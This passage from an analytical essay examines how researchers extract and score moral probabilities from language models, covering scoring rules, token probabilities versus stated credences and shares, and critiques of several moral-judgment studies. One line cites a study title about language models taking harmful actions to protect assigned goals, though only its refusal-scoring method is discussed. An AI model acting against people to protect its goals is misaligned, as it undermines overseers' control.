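For s = 0.6 this equals 0.6 − 0.2 × p, which falls as p rises, so the best answer is p = 1. If s is below one half, the best answer is p = 0.

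| Probability given, when s = 0.6 | Expected distance | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | infinite |

Lower is better in every column. The Brier and log scores are best at 0.60, so they are proper scoring rules, while absolute distance is not. Baan and colleagues call total variation distance a proper scoring rule, but a forecaster is guaranteed to do best by reporting its true belief only if the score uses the exact human distribution. Their 100 annotators per item come close to that, but most datasets do not.

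Adding a few annotators does not fully solve the problem, because the best answer is the median of the shares that the sample might show. If 90 percent of people condemn an act and a random sample of three people labels it, answering 1 gives an expected distance of 0.10, while answering 0.9 gives 0.15. Jensen-Shannon divergence has a milder version of the same fault. If 60 percent of people condemn an act and one person labels it, the best answer is about 0.66. The Brier score and the KL divergence from people to the model remain proper with any number of annotators.

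The LeWiDi competition's irony data has between 2 and 21 annotators per item, about five on average, and the organisers rank systems by Manhattan distance. One team trained its model to minimise absolute error to match the ranking measure, and tied for first place. Such training pushes predictions towards the median of a small sample, which may differ from the population share.

### The advantage of a flat prediction

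A model that answers 0.5 whatever the question will fit any evenly divided population. Its good score doesn't distinguish it from a model that has learned which acts divide people.

Kohli tested this with label smoothing, which mixes each majority label with an equal probability for every answer. With heavy smoothing and three possible answers, every training target assigned 67 percent to the majority answer and 17 percent to each of the others. The table gives KL divergence from the human distribution, where lower is better.

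| Training target | Least divided third of items | Middle third | Most divided third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Majority labels, heavily smoothed | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Shares of 100 annotators | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing gave the best fit on the most divided items and by far the worst on the clear ones. The model had not learned to tell divided items from clear ones. Its entropy correlated at 0.45 with people's, compared with 0.49 for training on plain majority labels and 0.64 for training on the share of annotators who chose each label.

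Kohli also split the Brier score into calibration error and resolution, which is how well a model separates items with different human distributions. More moderate smoothing reduced calibration error from 0.033 to 0.012 but barely changed resolution, from 0.160 to 0.161. Training on the human distributions reduced calibration error to 0.005 and raised resolution to 0.171. In the earlier example with shares of 0.9 and 0.3, the model that always gives 0.6 has no calibration error and no resolution.

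When people are evenly divided on a moral question, always predicting 0.5 is hard to beat. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared language models with Reddit users on 1,618 dilemmas, with about 32 human judgments each. They measured the difference between the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of a model's repeated answers that did. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the average difference was 0.34 for OpenAI's GPT models and about 0.3 for a panel of different models. Always answering 0.5 would be off by at most 0.1 when the split is 60–40 or closer.

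The panel's average distance from the human distribution over all the dilemmas was 0.22, and the best single models averaged 0.25. Russo and colleagues describe the dilemmas as almost evenly spread over levels of consensus from 50 to 100 percent. If so, a model that always answered 0.5 would also average about 0.25. The researchers are right that the models often settled on one verdict where people were divided, but a model could close that gap by answering 0.5 every time, without learning anything about moral disagreement.

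One remedy is to score predictions against a flat one, which gives every answer equal probability. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting people's answers, gives 100 points for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the flat prediction. Ten of the 45 models tested scored below 0. The formula divides a prediction's distance from the human distribution by the flat prediction's average distance over a whole dataset. Dividing separately for each question would penalize errors much more heavily near an even split. A prediction of 0.9 when the share is 0.6 would score −200, while an equally large error, 0.65 for a share of 0.95, would score +33. At exactly 50–50, the formula would divide by zero.

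A constant prediction need not be 50–50. LeWiDi's organisers included a baseline that gave every item the most common distribution in the training data. On the irony data, its total variation distance was 0.26, compared with 0.21 for the best system. Two teams did worse than the baseline. Each item had about five annotators, so much of the best system's 0.21 may be sampling error.

### Current practice in a study of ambiguous digits

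Researchers increasingly report several measures together. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of whether texts and images support a statement, reports total variation distance, Jensen-Shannon distance, and accuracy against the majority label. It separately compares the models' uncertainty with people's.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, also reject ECE for items on which people disagree. Their main measure is KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, and they check it with the Brier score. They asked 480 people to label handwritten digits and computer-generated ambiguous ones, with about six people labeling each image. They trained small networks either on the majority label or on soft labels, which spread probability over several digits.

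They also scored unanimous and disputed images separately, which prevents easy images from hiding poor performance on hard ones. For one network on the ambiguous set, soft labels almost halved the divergence on disputed images, from 0.905 to 0.479, while accuracy rose only from 61 to 65 percent. On unanimous images the divergence barely changed, from 0.266 to 0.262. The result may not carry over to moral questions because the study used simple images and small networks.

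Soft labels of this kind can mix one person's doubt with disagreement between people. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit, and in one version "unsure" counted half as much as "yes". If all six say "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1, each contributes two thirds to 7 and one third to 1, and the average is the same as if four people saw only a 7 and two saw only a 1. A model's distance from that average therefore cannot show whether the model has matched hesitant individuals or a divided group. Pavlovic and colleagues separately record how many annotators were unsure, which distinguishes the two cases. Moral surveys could do the same by asking people for a verdict and how sure they are.

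### What a perfect fit leaves open

Even a distance of 0 does not mean that the majority is right. A model could have perfectly predicted a poll of slaveholders about the morality of slavery.

The fit also doesn't reveal the model's own credence. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the share of people who think the secrecy was wrong is 0.60, while its own credence that it was wrong is 0.95. Its credence is 0.35 away from the human distribution, but this is not by itself an error. Training the model to reduce that distance could replace its credence with a prediction about other people, and a user might not notice.

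The fit also applies only to the people surveyed and the question they answered, and even one sample may contain several groups. If 90 percent of one half of a town and 30 percent of the other half condemn the secrecy, a probability of 0.60 fits the town perfectly but is 0.30 away from each half. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that the overall distribution may not represent the groups within it. For example, the town's average may be of little use to someone seeking advice from a particular religious community.

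### Whether there is one kind of miscalibration

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, proposed in November 2026 that false confidence and lack of diversity are facets of the same failure. They call it miscalibration, a systematic mismatch between a model's confidence and reality, and distinguish four facets:

| Facet | Example | What should match |
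|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, a model picks 7 over 60 percent of the time | Its choices and the requested distribution |
| Semantic | A model confidently counts two Rs in "strawberry" | Its confidence and how often it is correct |
| Distributional | A model gives almost the same answer every time to a divisive survey question | Its range of answers and a reference distribution |
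| Metacognitive | A model writes a thousand tokens to add 2 and 3 | Its estimate of its own ability and its actual success |

They consider the objection that these are separate problems with separate causes. They reply that models represent their own uncertainty poorly, and that separate fixes leave this common weakness in place. Sampling more randomly, for instance, makes answers more varied but does not teach a model which questions have one right answer and which have many. They do not claim that one remedy would work for all four facets. They do cite some evidence of a common cause, from studies in which the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant damaged both its calibration and the diversity of its answers.

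For moral questions, however, the shared word covers two targets. Suppose the secrecy was wrong, the arguments for that conclusion are strong, and 60 percent of people accept it. The semantically calibrated confidence might be 0.95, while the distributional target is 0.60. A model would need to give two numbers to meet both. The appeal to a model's own uncertainty also fits the distributional facet badly, because a model with an exact estimate of the share should still spread its predictions over both answers.

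Hu, Zhang and colleagues formally define calibration by comparing confidence only with correctness, and they say they use the word this way unless they state otherwise. Their distributional facet needs a different definition because it compares two distributions and may involve no correct answer.

Improving one score can worsen another. When Kohli trained models on the share of people who chose each label instead of on the majority label, KL divergence from the human distribution fell from 0.226 to 0.136, but ECE against the majority label rose from 0.036 to 0.098. This doesn't directly test semantic calibration, because the majority label is not the same as moral truth.

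The proposal is more convincing as a checklist. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found no calibration results in the reports for any of the major post-GPT-4 model releases they surveyed, and they recommend publishing such results along with measures of diversity. But a model can be more diverse than the population and still fit it poorly. If it divides its answers evenly about an act that 95 percent of people condemn, it is 0.45 away from the population. Hu, Zhang and colleagues suggest first asking which distribution a model should produce. For a moral probability, answering that requires first deciding whether the number is a credence or a predicted share.

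## Four ways to get a probability from a language model

Before researchers can score a model's probability, they have to obtain one. They mainly use four procedures, shown here for the secretive millionaire.

| Procedure | Example prompt | What researchers compute |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | "Someone hid from their partner that they were a millionaire. Was this wrong? 1: wrong. 2: not wrong. Answer with 1 or 2." | The probability of "1", divided by the combined probability of "1" and "2" |
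| Sampling frequency | The same prompt, submitted 100 times | The fraction of replies that are "1" |
| Stated credence | "How likely is it that hiding this was wrong? Answer with a percentage." | The number in the reply |
| Stated share | "What percentage of commenters on r/AmItheAsshole would say that hiding this was wrong?" | The number in the reply |

A stated credence is meant to measure c, and a stated share is meant to measure ŝ. Either can be inaccurate, but the prompt specifies which quantity the model should report. Token probabilities and sampling frequencies come from prompting the model only for a verdict, so interpreting them as c or ŝ requires a further assumption.

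Small changes to the question can change which quantity it measures. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses scenarios about reporting wrongdoing by people of varying closeness, and includes separate questions about what is morally right, what people would do and what the model would decide. A forecast of what people would do is not ŝ, because someone might protect a friend while believing it is wrong.

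### Next-token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling method then picks one. Researchers can read the probabilities before a token is picked. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) labels two options "1" and "2", so that a single token expresses the whole choice, and rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.57 and "2" has 0.38, the rescaled probability of "1" is 0.57/0.95 = 0.60.

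Rescaling hides how much probability went to other tokens. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reads a model's judgment from evaluative words such as "wrong" and "acceptable". In one test with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, these words received only 2 to 16 percent of the probability. Adding two introductory sentences to the prompt raised this to between 31 and 63 percent. If the total is 2 percent, a rescaled probability of 0.60 describes a choice between words that the model would produce only 2 percent of the time.

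Irrelevant text can also change the result. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding negative but irrelevant text to descriptions of everyday situations raised the probability of a "wrong" verdict by 48 percent in Gemma 3 4B, the most affected model. Additions to r/AmItheAsshole dilemmas changed the verdicts too, but the direction varied between models.

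### Repeated sampling

If a model's whole reply is "1" or "2" and the temperature is 1, the frequency of each reply estimates its next-token probability. With 100 replies and a probability of 0.6, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Sampling is useful when a provider does not release token probabilities, or when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Russo and colleagues, for example, submitted each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it.

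Temperature changes how often the model gives each answer without changing anything it has learned. A model that assigns "wrong" a next-token probability of 0.60 answers "wrong" 69 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88 percent at 0.2, and every time at 0.

The probability also depends on how the method treats refusals. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes an earlier method that averages over several wordings and both orders of the options, which reduces the influence of any one prompt. It excludes refusals and assigns a probability of one half when a question gets no valid reply. A model that always refuses therefore gets the same score as one that answers "wrong" half the time.

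Even without these problems, the frequency can differ from c. Suppose a model's credence that the secrecy was wrong is 0.6, and its training has rewarded correct answers. If it always says "wrong", it has a 60 percent chance of being correct. If it says "wrong" only 60 percent of the time, its chance of being correct is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent. The better policy is to say "wrong" every time, which gives a frequency of 1.

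The same calculation applies if the model's task is to guess a random commenter's verdict and its predicted share is 0.6. So a frequency of 1 is compatible with any credence or predicted share above one half.

A frequency of 0.6 is also hard to interpret. The model might be imitating the mix of opinions in its training data, or its verdict might depend on the reasoning it happens to write. Researchers can treat the frequency as a predicted share if they ask the model to imitate a random member of the group and have checked that it can sample accurately.

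### The case against treating token probabilities as beliefs

*Express Your Doubts*, by Wagner and Abend, generalizes this point by distinguishing how often people write something, which answer is best to give, and how likely an event is. The first stage of training, on large amounts of ordinary text, fits a model's probabilities to what people write. Later stages train it to give good responses. When a reward applies to individual replies, the average reward is highest if the model puts all its probability on the best one, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. None of these stages directly trains the token probabilities to match the probabilities of events.

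How often a model gives an answer would match the event's probability only if the model estimated that probability accurately and gave each answer as often as the estimate implies. What people choose to mention can distort the estimate. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. And if the goal is accuracy, a model should not vary its answers to match its estimate, as the 60 percent example shows.

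Wagner and Abend use this to reinterpret the common finding that chatbots are overconfident. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60 percent chance that someone was born on a certain date, and no other date is more likely. It should give that date every time. On this view, the 100 percent frequency of the answer and its 60 percent accuracy aren't supposed to match, so researchers who compare them may mistakenly call the model badly calibrated.

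Their remedy is to ask the model for the probability itself, which they call second-order prediction. The most accurate reply is then "60 percent", so a reward for accuracy no longer favours an extreme number. They admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too, though less so than token probabilities, but they regard this as a limit of current models that better training could fix.

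They make a similar argument about populations. In a 2022 survey of American adults, roughly 80 percent said that the Earth is round, 10 percent that it is flat and 10 percent that they were unsure. A model that sampled its answers in these proportions would tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. A reply that described the split would give every user the same information without telling anyone that the Earth is flat.

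Token probabilities can still reveal judgments that models don't reliably state when asked, as Hu and Levy found in 2023. Wagner and Abend reply that continuing a text and answering a question about how it continues are different tasks. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should give "are" a probability close to how often it follows that phrase in text. A model asked which word is most likely to follow should say "are" almost every time, if "are" is the most common continuation. This explains why the measurements differ, and a researcher studying grammar may want the frequency in text. For a moral question, that frequency is at best a rough guide to what people write, which may differ from both the group's opinions and the model's credence.

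### Whether a stated probability predicts other answers

A stated probability is of little use as a credence if it is unrelated to the model's other answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for such a connection in nine models across three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each domain had 500 cases, with 16 prompts per case. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating of how likely the event was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

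They then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number, z, influences all 16 answers about a case. They interpret z, which lies between 0 and 1, as the language model's degree of belief. For each decision:

log-odds of choosing the action = α + β × log-odds of z

The values of α and β depend on the prompt, but z is the same for all prompts about one case. If a language model's answers were unrelated to one another, z would not help predict them.

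In the most capable models, z predicted the answers well, and the single stated probability provided over 90 percent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got by inferring z from all the answers except the one they were predicting. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute. These models also often chose an action only at a higher probability if the prompt described it as a bet, even when the payoffs were equivalent.

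The 90 percent figure measures how well the predictions rank cases, compared with chance. A model that exaggerated all its probabilities in the same way could still score well, so the figure does not show that a stated probability of 0.6 is accurate. A probability taken from a single reply is also noisy. When two of the models wrote out their reasoning first, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities for the same case depended on which reasoning they had written. Averaging several replies would reduce this noise.

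All of the questions had factual answers, and none of the domains was moral. With moral questions, one hidden number could predict a model's verdicts even if that number were the model's predicted share. A model that based every answer on what most people think would look just as consistent as one with its own view. Researchers could tell the two apart only by using acts for which c and ŝ differ.

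### Describing opinions and simulating them

Stated shares are usually more accurate than simulated answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found this in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, where they asked models to represent groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country. The questions came from American and international opinion surveys and a new survey about which books people would read. The models gave each group's opinions in three ways: as percentages, as a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and through the token probabilities of a single answer.

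The table gives the average total variation distance from the human distribution for the three models tested in all three ways. Lower values are better.

| Model | Stated shares | 30 simulated answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.363, so the token probabilities were worse than a prediction that used no information about the group. Temperature scaling reduced GPT-4's score to 0.273 but left Llama's at 0.469.

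Meister and colleagues called the difference between describing opinions and simulating them the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". They measured it as the increase in error when a model simulated 30 answers instead of stating the shares. The increase ranged from 9 percent for GPT-3.5 to 44 percent for Anthropic's Opus. Some of it is sampling error, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would be an average distance of 0.115 from that distribution. Sampling error cannot explain the poor results for token probabilities, which involve no sampling.

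The stated shares were still quite inaccurate. On the American survey and the book survey, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people who guessed the same groups' opinions. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on such guesses.

They also ran a simpler test in which the prompt gave the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked for a simulated flip. The token probabilities were often far from the stated value, although the same models could report it correctly. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) report that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave heads a probability of 0.678 when the prompt had set it at 0.005. The preference for the best answer that Wagner and Abend describe cannot explain this error, because a model that always chose the more likely outcome would have given heads a probability of 0.

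Later stages of training seem to make the problem worse. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that models trained to follow instructions sampled less accurately than their original versions in every model family they could compare. The gap grew with each further stage of training. Asking a model for the whole distribution at once, instead of combining the answers of simulated individuals, more than halved the error against human surveys.

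More recent models have a similar weakness. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that general-purpose models tended to understate the diversity of human responses. Models trained specifically on behavioural data preserved more of that diversity but predicted the average response less accurately.

The gap is not permanent, however. Arabi and colleagues trained their small model by generating 64 answers to a prompt and rewarding each answer according to:

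2 × (its target probability − its frequency among the other 63 answers)

The training rewards answers that appear too rarely and penalizes answers that appear too often. On new prompts about opinions and drawing balls from an urn, it removed 80 to 92 percent of the error beyond what chance would produce. On the book survey, which was not part of the training, it removed 61 to 72 percent. These prompts stated the target shares, so the experiment mainly tested whether the model could sample from given shares. When the prompts left the shares out, training still removed 56 to 69 percent. For a model trained this way, a sampling frequency can reasonably serve as a predicted share.

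### *Speak vs. Know*

A model's stated shares and its simulated answers can even differ on which opinion is the most common. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured how often this happens in three open models, using World Values Survey data from 66 countries and regions. One prompt asked a model to simulate an answer from, for example, "a typical respondent from Mongolia" and reply with one letter. They call the token probabilities over the answer options the "behavior distribution". Another prompt asked for the distribution of answers from the same group, and they call these stated shares the "knowledge distribution".

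| Model | Alignment of token probabilities | Alignment of stated shares | Questions with the same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 | 0.875 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 | 0.865 | 62.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 | 0.843 | 60.5% |

Alignment is based on Wasserstein distance and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The stated shares matched human opinion better in all three models, but their top answer differed from the token probabilities' top answer on an average of 37 percent of questions. For example, the stated shares could have most people in a country considering an act acceptable, while "wrong" gets the highest token probability when the model simulates one of those people.

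The stated shares were no better overall than the token probabilities at identifying the most common human answer. With partial credit for near misses, their top answers scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 for the token probabilities. But the stated shares were closer to human opinion in how evenly they spread probability over the answers. Liu and colleagues measured this with entropy, rescaled so that an even spread scores 1, using prompts that did not name a country. Human opinion averaged 0.77, the stated shares 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

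The simulated answers may have varied so little partly because the prompt asked for "a typical respondent." If 60 percent of a country would call an act wrong, a typical respondent could reasonably say "wrong" every time. Asking for a respondent chosen at random would test simulation more fairly. The coin experiments suggest that a gap would remain, because they found one even though their prompts clearly asked for a random outcome.

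High alignment can also be misleading. When the prompt did not name a country, Mongolia had the second-highest alignment with OLMo's stated shares of all the countries and regions, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion in the survey is spread almost evenly over the answers, so giving every answer the same probability would score 0.863 for Mongolia, compared with 0.800 for the United States. OLMo improved on this by 0.025 for Mongolia (to 0.888) and by 0.092 for the United States (to 0.892). It also gave the same shares for every country, so its high score for Mongolia could not show that it knew anything about Mongolian opinion.

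### Whether blending the two distributions makes sense

Liu and colleagues propose combining the two distributions:

blend = w × token probability + (1 − w) × stated share

They choose the weight w to keep the blend close to the stated shares, and penalize any blend whose top answer differs from that of the token probabilities. In tests on six models and three opinion datasets, the blend's top answer matched that of the token probabilities 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the stated shares alone. The average total variation distance from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The blend's entropy was 0.73, close to the human figure of 0.75.

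It is unclear what the blended number is a probability of. Suppose a model gives the token for "wrong" a probability of 0.95, but its stated estimate is that only 40 percent of people would say "wrong". On the American opinion survey, the fitted weight on the token probability ranged from 0.24 for GPT-4.1 to 0.89 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Those weights would give blends of 0.53 and 0.89. Neither blend is the model's estimate of public opinion (0.40) or its probability of answering "wrong" (0.95), and there is no reason to think either is its credence.

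Someone could build a system that matches the blend by using the model's simulated answer with probability w and otherwise drawing an answer from the model's stated shares. Its answers would fit human opinion less well than answers drawn from the stated shares alone.

Liu and colleagues score each method by its rate of agreement with the model's top answer minus its distance from human opinion. The blend scores well partly because the fitting procedure directly encourages this agreement. A test of everyday cultural knowledge provides more independent support. In 10 of 12 comparisons across 11 countries, a model's accuracy on the test correlated more strongly with alignment scores based on the blend than with scores based on stated shares. This suggests blending may correct some misleading country rankings, but it does not give the blended probability a clear meaning. The paper's recommendation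 to report how often the two top answers agree is useful even without the blend.

### How reasoning affects predictions of disagreement

Written reasoning could help a model account for why people disagree, or it could lead the model to a single answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using 60 setups that combined three approaches to reasoning, five model sizes, prompts with and without examples, and stated or sampled probabilities. The tasks were detecting hate speech, identifying emotions and comparing the helpfulness of chatbot replies.

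They compared ordinary chat models with models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as maths problems. They tested the chat models with and without chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to reason in writing before answering. The table gives the average difference between the stated and actual shares on items that strongly divided annotators, when the prompts contained no examples.

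| Task | Chat model, no reasoning | Chat model, chain-of-thought | Model trained with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Chain-of-thought improved the chat models' predictions on every task. It also helped in 70 percent of the comparisons on divisive items when Ni and colleagues included prompts with examples. The models trained with verifiable rewards beat the chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons on these items. In the table, however, they usually did better than chat models without reasoning, though worse than those with chain-of-thought. When the prompts included examples, the models trained with verifiable rewards had the largest average error on four of the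 five tasks. Results on randomly chosen items were mixed.

All the models did poorly on the divisive items. The minority share was always between one third and one half, so always predicting 0.5 would have been off by at most 0.17, which is less than any average error in the table.

To look for an explanation, Ni and colleagues read the reasoning for 40 items. The models trained with verifiable rewards usually focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way. The chat models paid more attention to differences in people's backgrounds. This difference fits how verifiable-reward training works, since it uses problems with one correct answer, but 40 items are too few to establish the cause.

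Ni and colleagues also found that stated shares were closer to human opinion than sampled answers in 98 percent of comparisons on the divisive items. But their sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. If 60 percent of annotators say "yes", the correct reply to that prompt is "yes" every time. The resulting frequency of 1 should therefore not be treated as a wrong prediction of the share.

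Other researchers have found that training with verifiable rewards improves the calibration of a model's confidence in its own answers. Ni and colleagues see no contradiction, because they regard calibration and predicting disagreement as separate abilities. The same training could therefore make a model's stated credences more reliable on questions with checkable answers while making its stated shares less accurate.

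## How moral evaluations mix the two readings

Most moral evaluations ask a language model for verdicts, count them and compare the counts with people's answers. Researchers often interpret the results by substituting one quantity for another:

| What researchers measure | What they take it to show |
|---|---|
| How often a model gives a verdict | What share of people the model expects to give it |
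| How much people disagree | How unsure the model should be |
| How far a model's probabilities are from people's answers | Whether the model is calibrated |
| How consistently a model repeats its verdict | How confident it is |

One study can make several of these substitutions, and some studies that make one also include checks that guard against another.

### Verdict frequencies compared with population shares

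Russo and colleagues built their Moral Dilemma Dataset from posts that appeared on r/AmItheAsshole in the second half of 2024. Because models train on Reddit text, the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each post without the forum's jargon. They kept only the 7.2 percent that GPT-4o mini did not identify as coming from the forum in any of three attempts. This left 1,618 dilemmas, with 51,776 judgments from commenters. The commenters judged the original posts while the models judged the retellings, so details lost in the retelling could explain some of the differences between their judgments.

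The prompt told each model that it was "an impartial moral evaluator" and asked whether the main person's behaviour was acceptable. The researchers submitted the prompt once for each human judgment. The share of "acceptable" answers differed between humans and models by an average of 0.25 for the best single models, and by about 0.34 on the dilemmas that divided people most.

A model with a settled view would produce such a gap even if it could predict every split exactly. Suppose a model knows how the commenters voted on each dilemma and always agrees with the majority. It gives the same answer every time it is asked for an impartial verdict on a dilemma. The gap then equals the minority's share of the vote, which is 0.40 for a 60–40 split and 0.05 for a 95–5 split. Its average gap over the whole dataset would be about 0.25, no better than the best single models in the study.

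The gap also depends on the sampling temperature, which does not change the information a model has about public opinion. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the gap rose for every model, from 0.25 to 0.34 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.29 to 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

If the frequencies are meant as predictions of how forum opinion divides, the study shows that a model's repeated verdicts are a poor sample of that opinion. It does not show that the models are mistaken about it, because no prompt asked them to predict it. The gap shows very little if the frequencies are meant as credences, because how often a model gives a verdict is not its credence in that verdict, and the commenters' votes do not settle which behaviour is acceptable.

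Some prompts came closer to asking for a sample of opinion by telling the model to answer as a Reddit user with a particular age and gender, or with a profile inferred from a real commenter's activity. The gaps were 0.29 and 0.27, respectively. But people of the same age and gender also disagree about moral questions, so a model that gives the most likely answer for each persona will still understate disagreement.

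Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap with a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each judgment, they draw a few values, such as honesty or autonomy, from those that commenters invoke on similar topics, and prompt the model to judge by them. The average gap fell to 0.08, compared with 0.22 for a panel of different models. It is also far smaller than the gap from always answering 0.5, so added randomness alone cannot explain the improvement. Because the prompts now imitate people with different priorities, the resulting frequency can reasonably be treated as a predicted share. It still does not indicate the model's own credence, because the prompt supplies the values.

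On the most divided dilemmas, the reported gap fell to 0.05, which is surprisingly small. Each dilemma had 32 human judgments on average. Even if a model drew 32 verdicts at random from the commenters' exact shares, the average gap would be about 0.07 near an even split. Unless these dilemmas had many more comments than average, the result needs checking on dilemmas whose comments were not used to supply the values.

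The study also compared the reasons given for the verdicts. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of those the models mentioned and 35.2 percent of those the commenters mentioned. This comparison has a similar problem, because one person asked to explain the same verdict 32 times would probably repeat the same few values.

Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the forum attracts people who are comfortable discussing personal experiences in public, so its votes may not represent wider opinion. They also point out that their measure assumes people ask a model the same question repeatedly, although users often see only one reply. They suggest that a single reply could set out several moral perspectives.

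### Human disagreement as a target for model uncertainty

Some researchers expect a model to be unsure wherever a question is hard for people. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested 28 models on two sets of scenarios. The first set had 687 scenarios in which one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The second had 680 in which neither action was clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die.

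Three annotators checked each clear scenario. For the ambiguous ones, the researchers wrote 100 examples by hand, used a language model to generate more, and reviewed the results themselves. The label "ambiguous" therefore describes how they designed a scenario, not a measured split in people's opinions.

Each prompt described a scenario and asked the model to choose between two actions. Three wordings and two orders of the options gave six versions of each scenario, and the researchers collected ten replies to each version of an ambiguous scenario. They averaged the frequency of each choice across the six versions and called the entropy of the result the model's uncertainty.

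As expected, most models showed no clear preference in ambiguous scenarios. GPT-4 and several others had clear preferences, with an average entropy of 0.7 bits, equivalent to choosing one action about 80 percent of the time.

Those preferences are not a mistake under either reading. The prompt asked the model to choose an action, not to forecast opinion. Even a model with a credence of 0.55 that refusing to help the mother die is right could sensibly refuse every time.

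Scherrer and colleagues separated two causes of high entropy. A model may vary its answers to the same version of a prompt, or its answer may change with the wording or the order of the options. Suppose a model always chooses the first option listed. Because the researchers reversed the order half the time, it chooses each option with an average frequency of 0.5, and its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. But its answer to any one version of the prompt never varies, so its average entropy within a version is 0. The researchers reported this within-version entropy alongside a measure of consistency between versions. By these measures, three small OpenAI models had high entropy in the clear scenarios mainly because they answered differently when the wording or order changed.

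Calling the quantity "consistency" avoids some of the confusion because it assumes nothing about whether the model should have been unsure. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) applies the same entropy formula to six replies per scenario and treats low values as a sign of stable answers.

More recent models do not fit the pattern that Scherrer and colleagues found. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, again using six versions of each prompt and ten replies to each version. In every scenario, one action broke a moral rule such as "do not kill". For 19 of the models, the median frequency of choosing that action was below 0.5, and for newer models from most providers it was below 0.25. The newer models give steadier verdicts, but this does not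 show that their credences have become more extreme.

The study mainly tested what changes a model's verdict. In one scenario, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang leader. The researchers added a sentence about preventing further deaths, described the hostages' screams, or replaced the hostages with the reader's own family. Such changes usually made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action.

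Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. They sorted both the human shares and the model frequencies into three classes: rule-breaking if above 0.6, rule-following if below 0.4, and ambiguous in between. A model counted as agreeing with people if both values fell into the same class. GPT-4o mini had the highest agreement, at 65 percent. This score has the same problem as the gap in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. If people split 55–45, a model that always chooses the more popular action counts as disagreeing with them.

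Comparing how far people and models shift does not remove the problem. Suppose a model always chooses the action it considers more likely to be right. If extra context raises its credence that breaking the rule is right from 0.10 to 0.40, its choices do not change, but a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 reverses them. Among people, a shift of 12 percentage points could mean that about one person in eight changed their mind while everybody else stayed certain.

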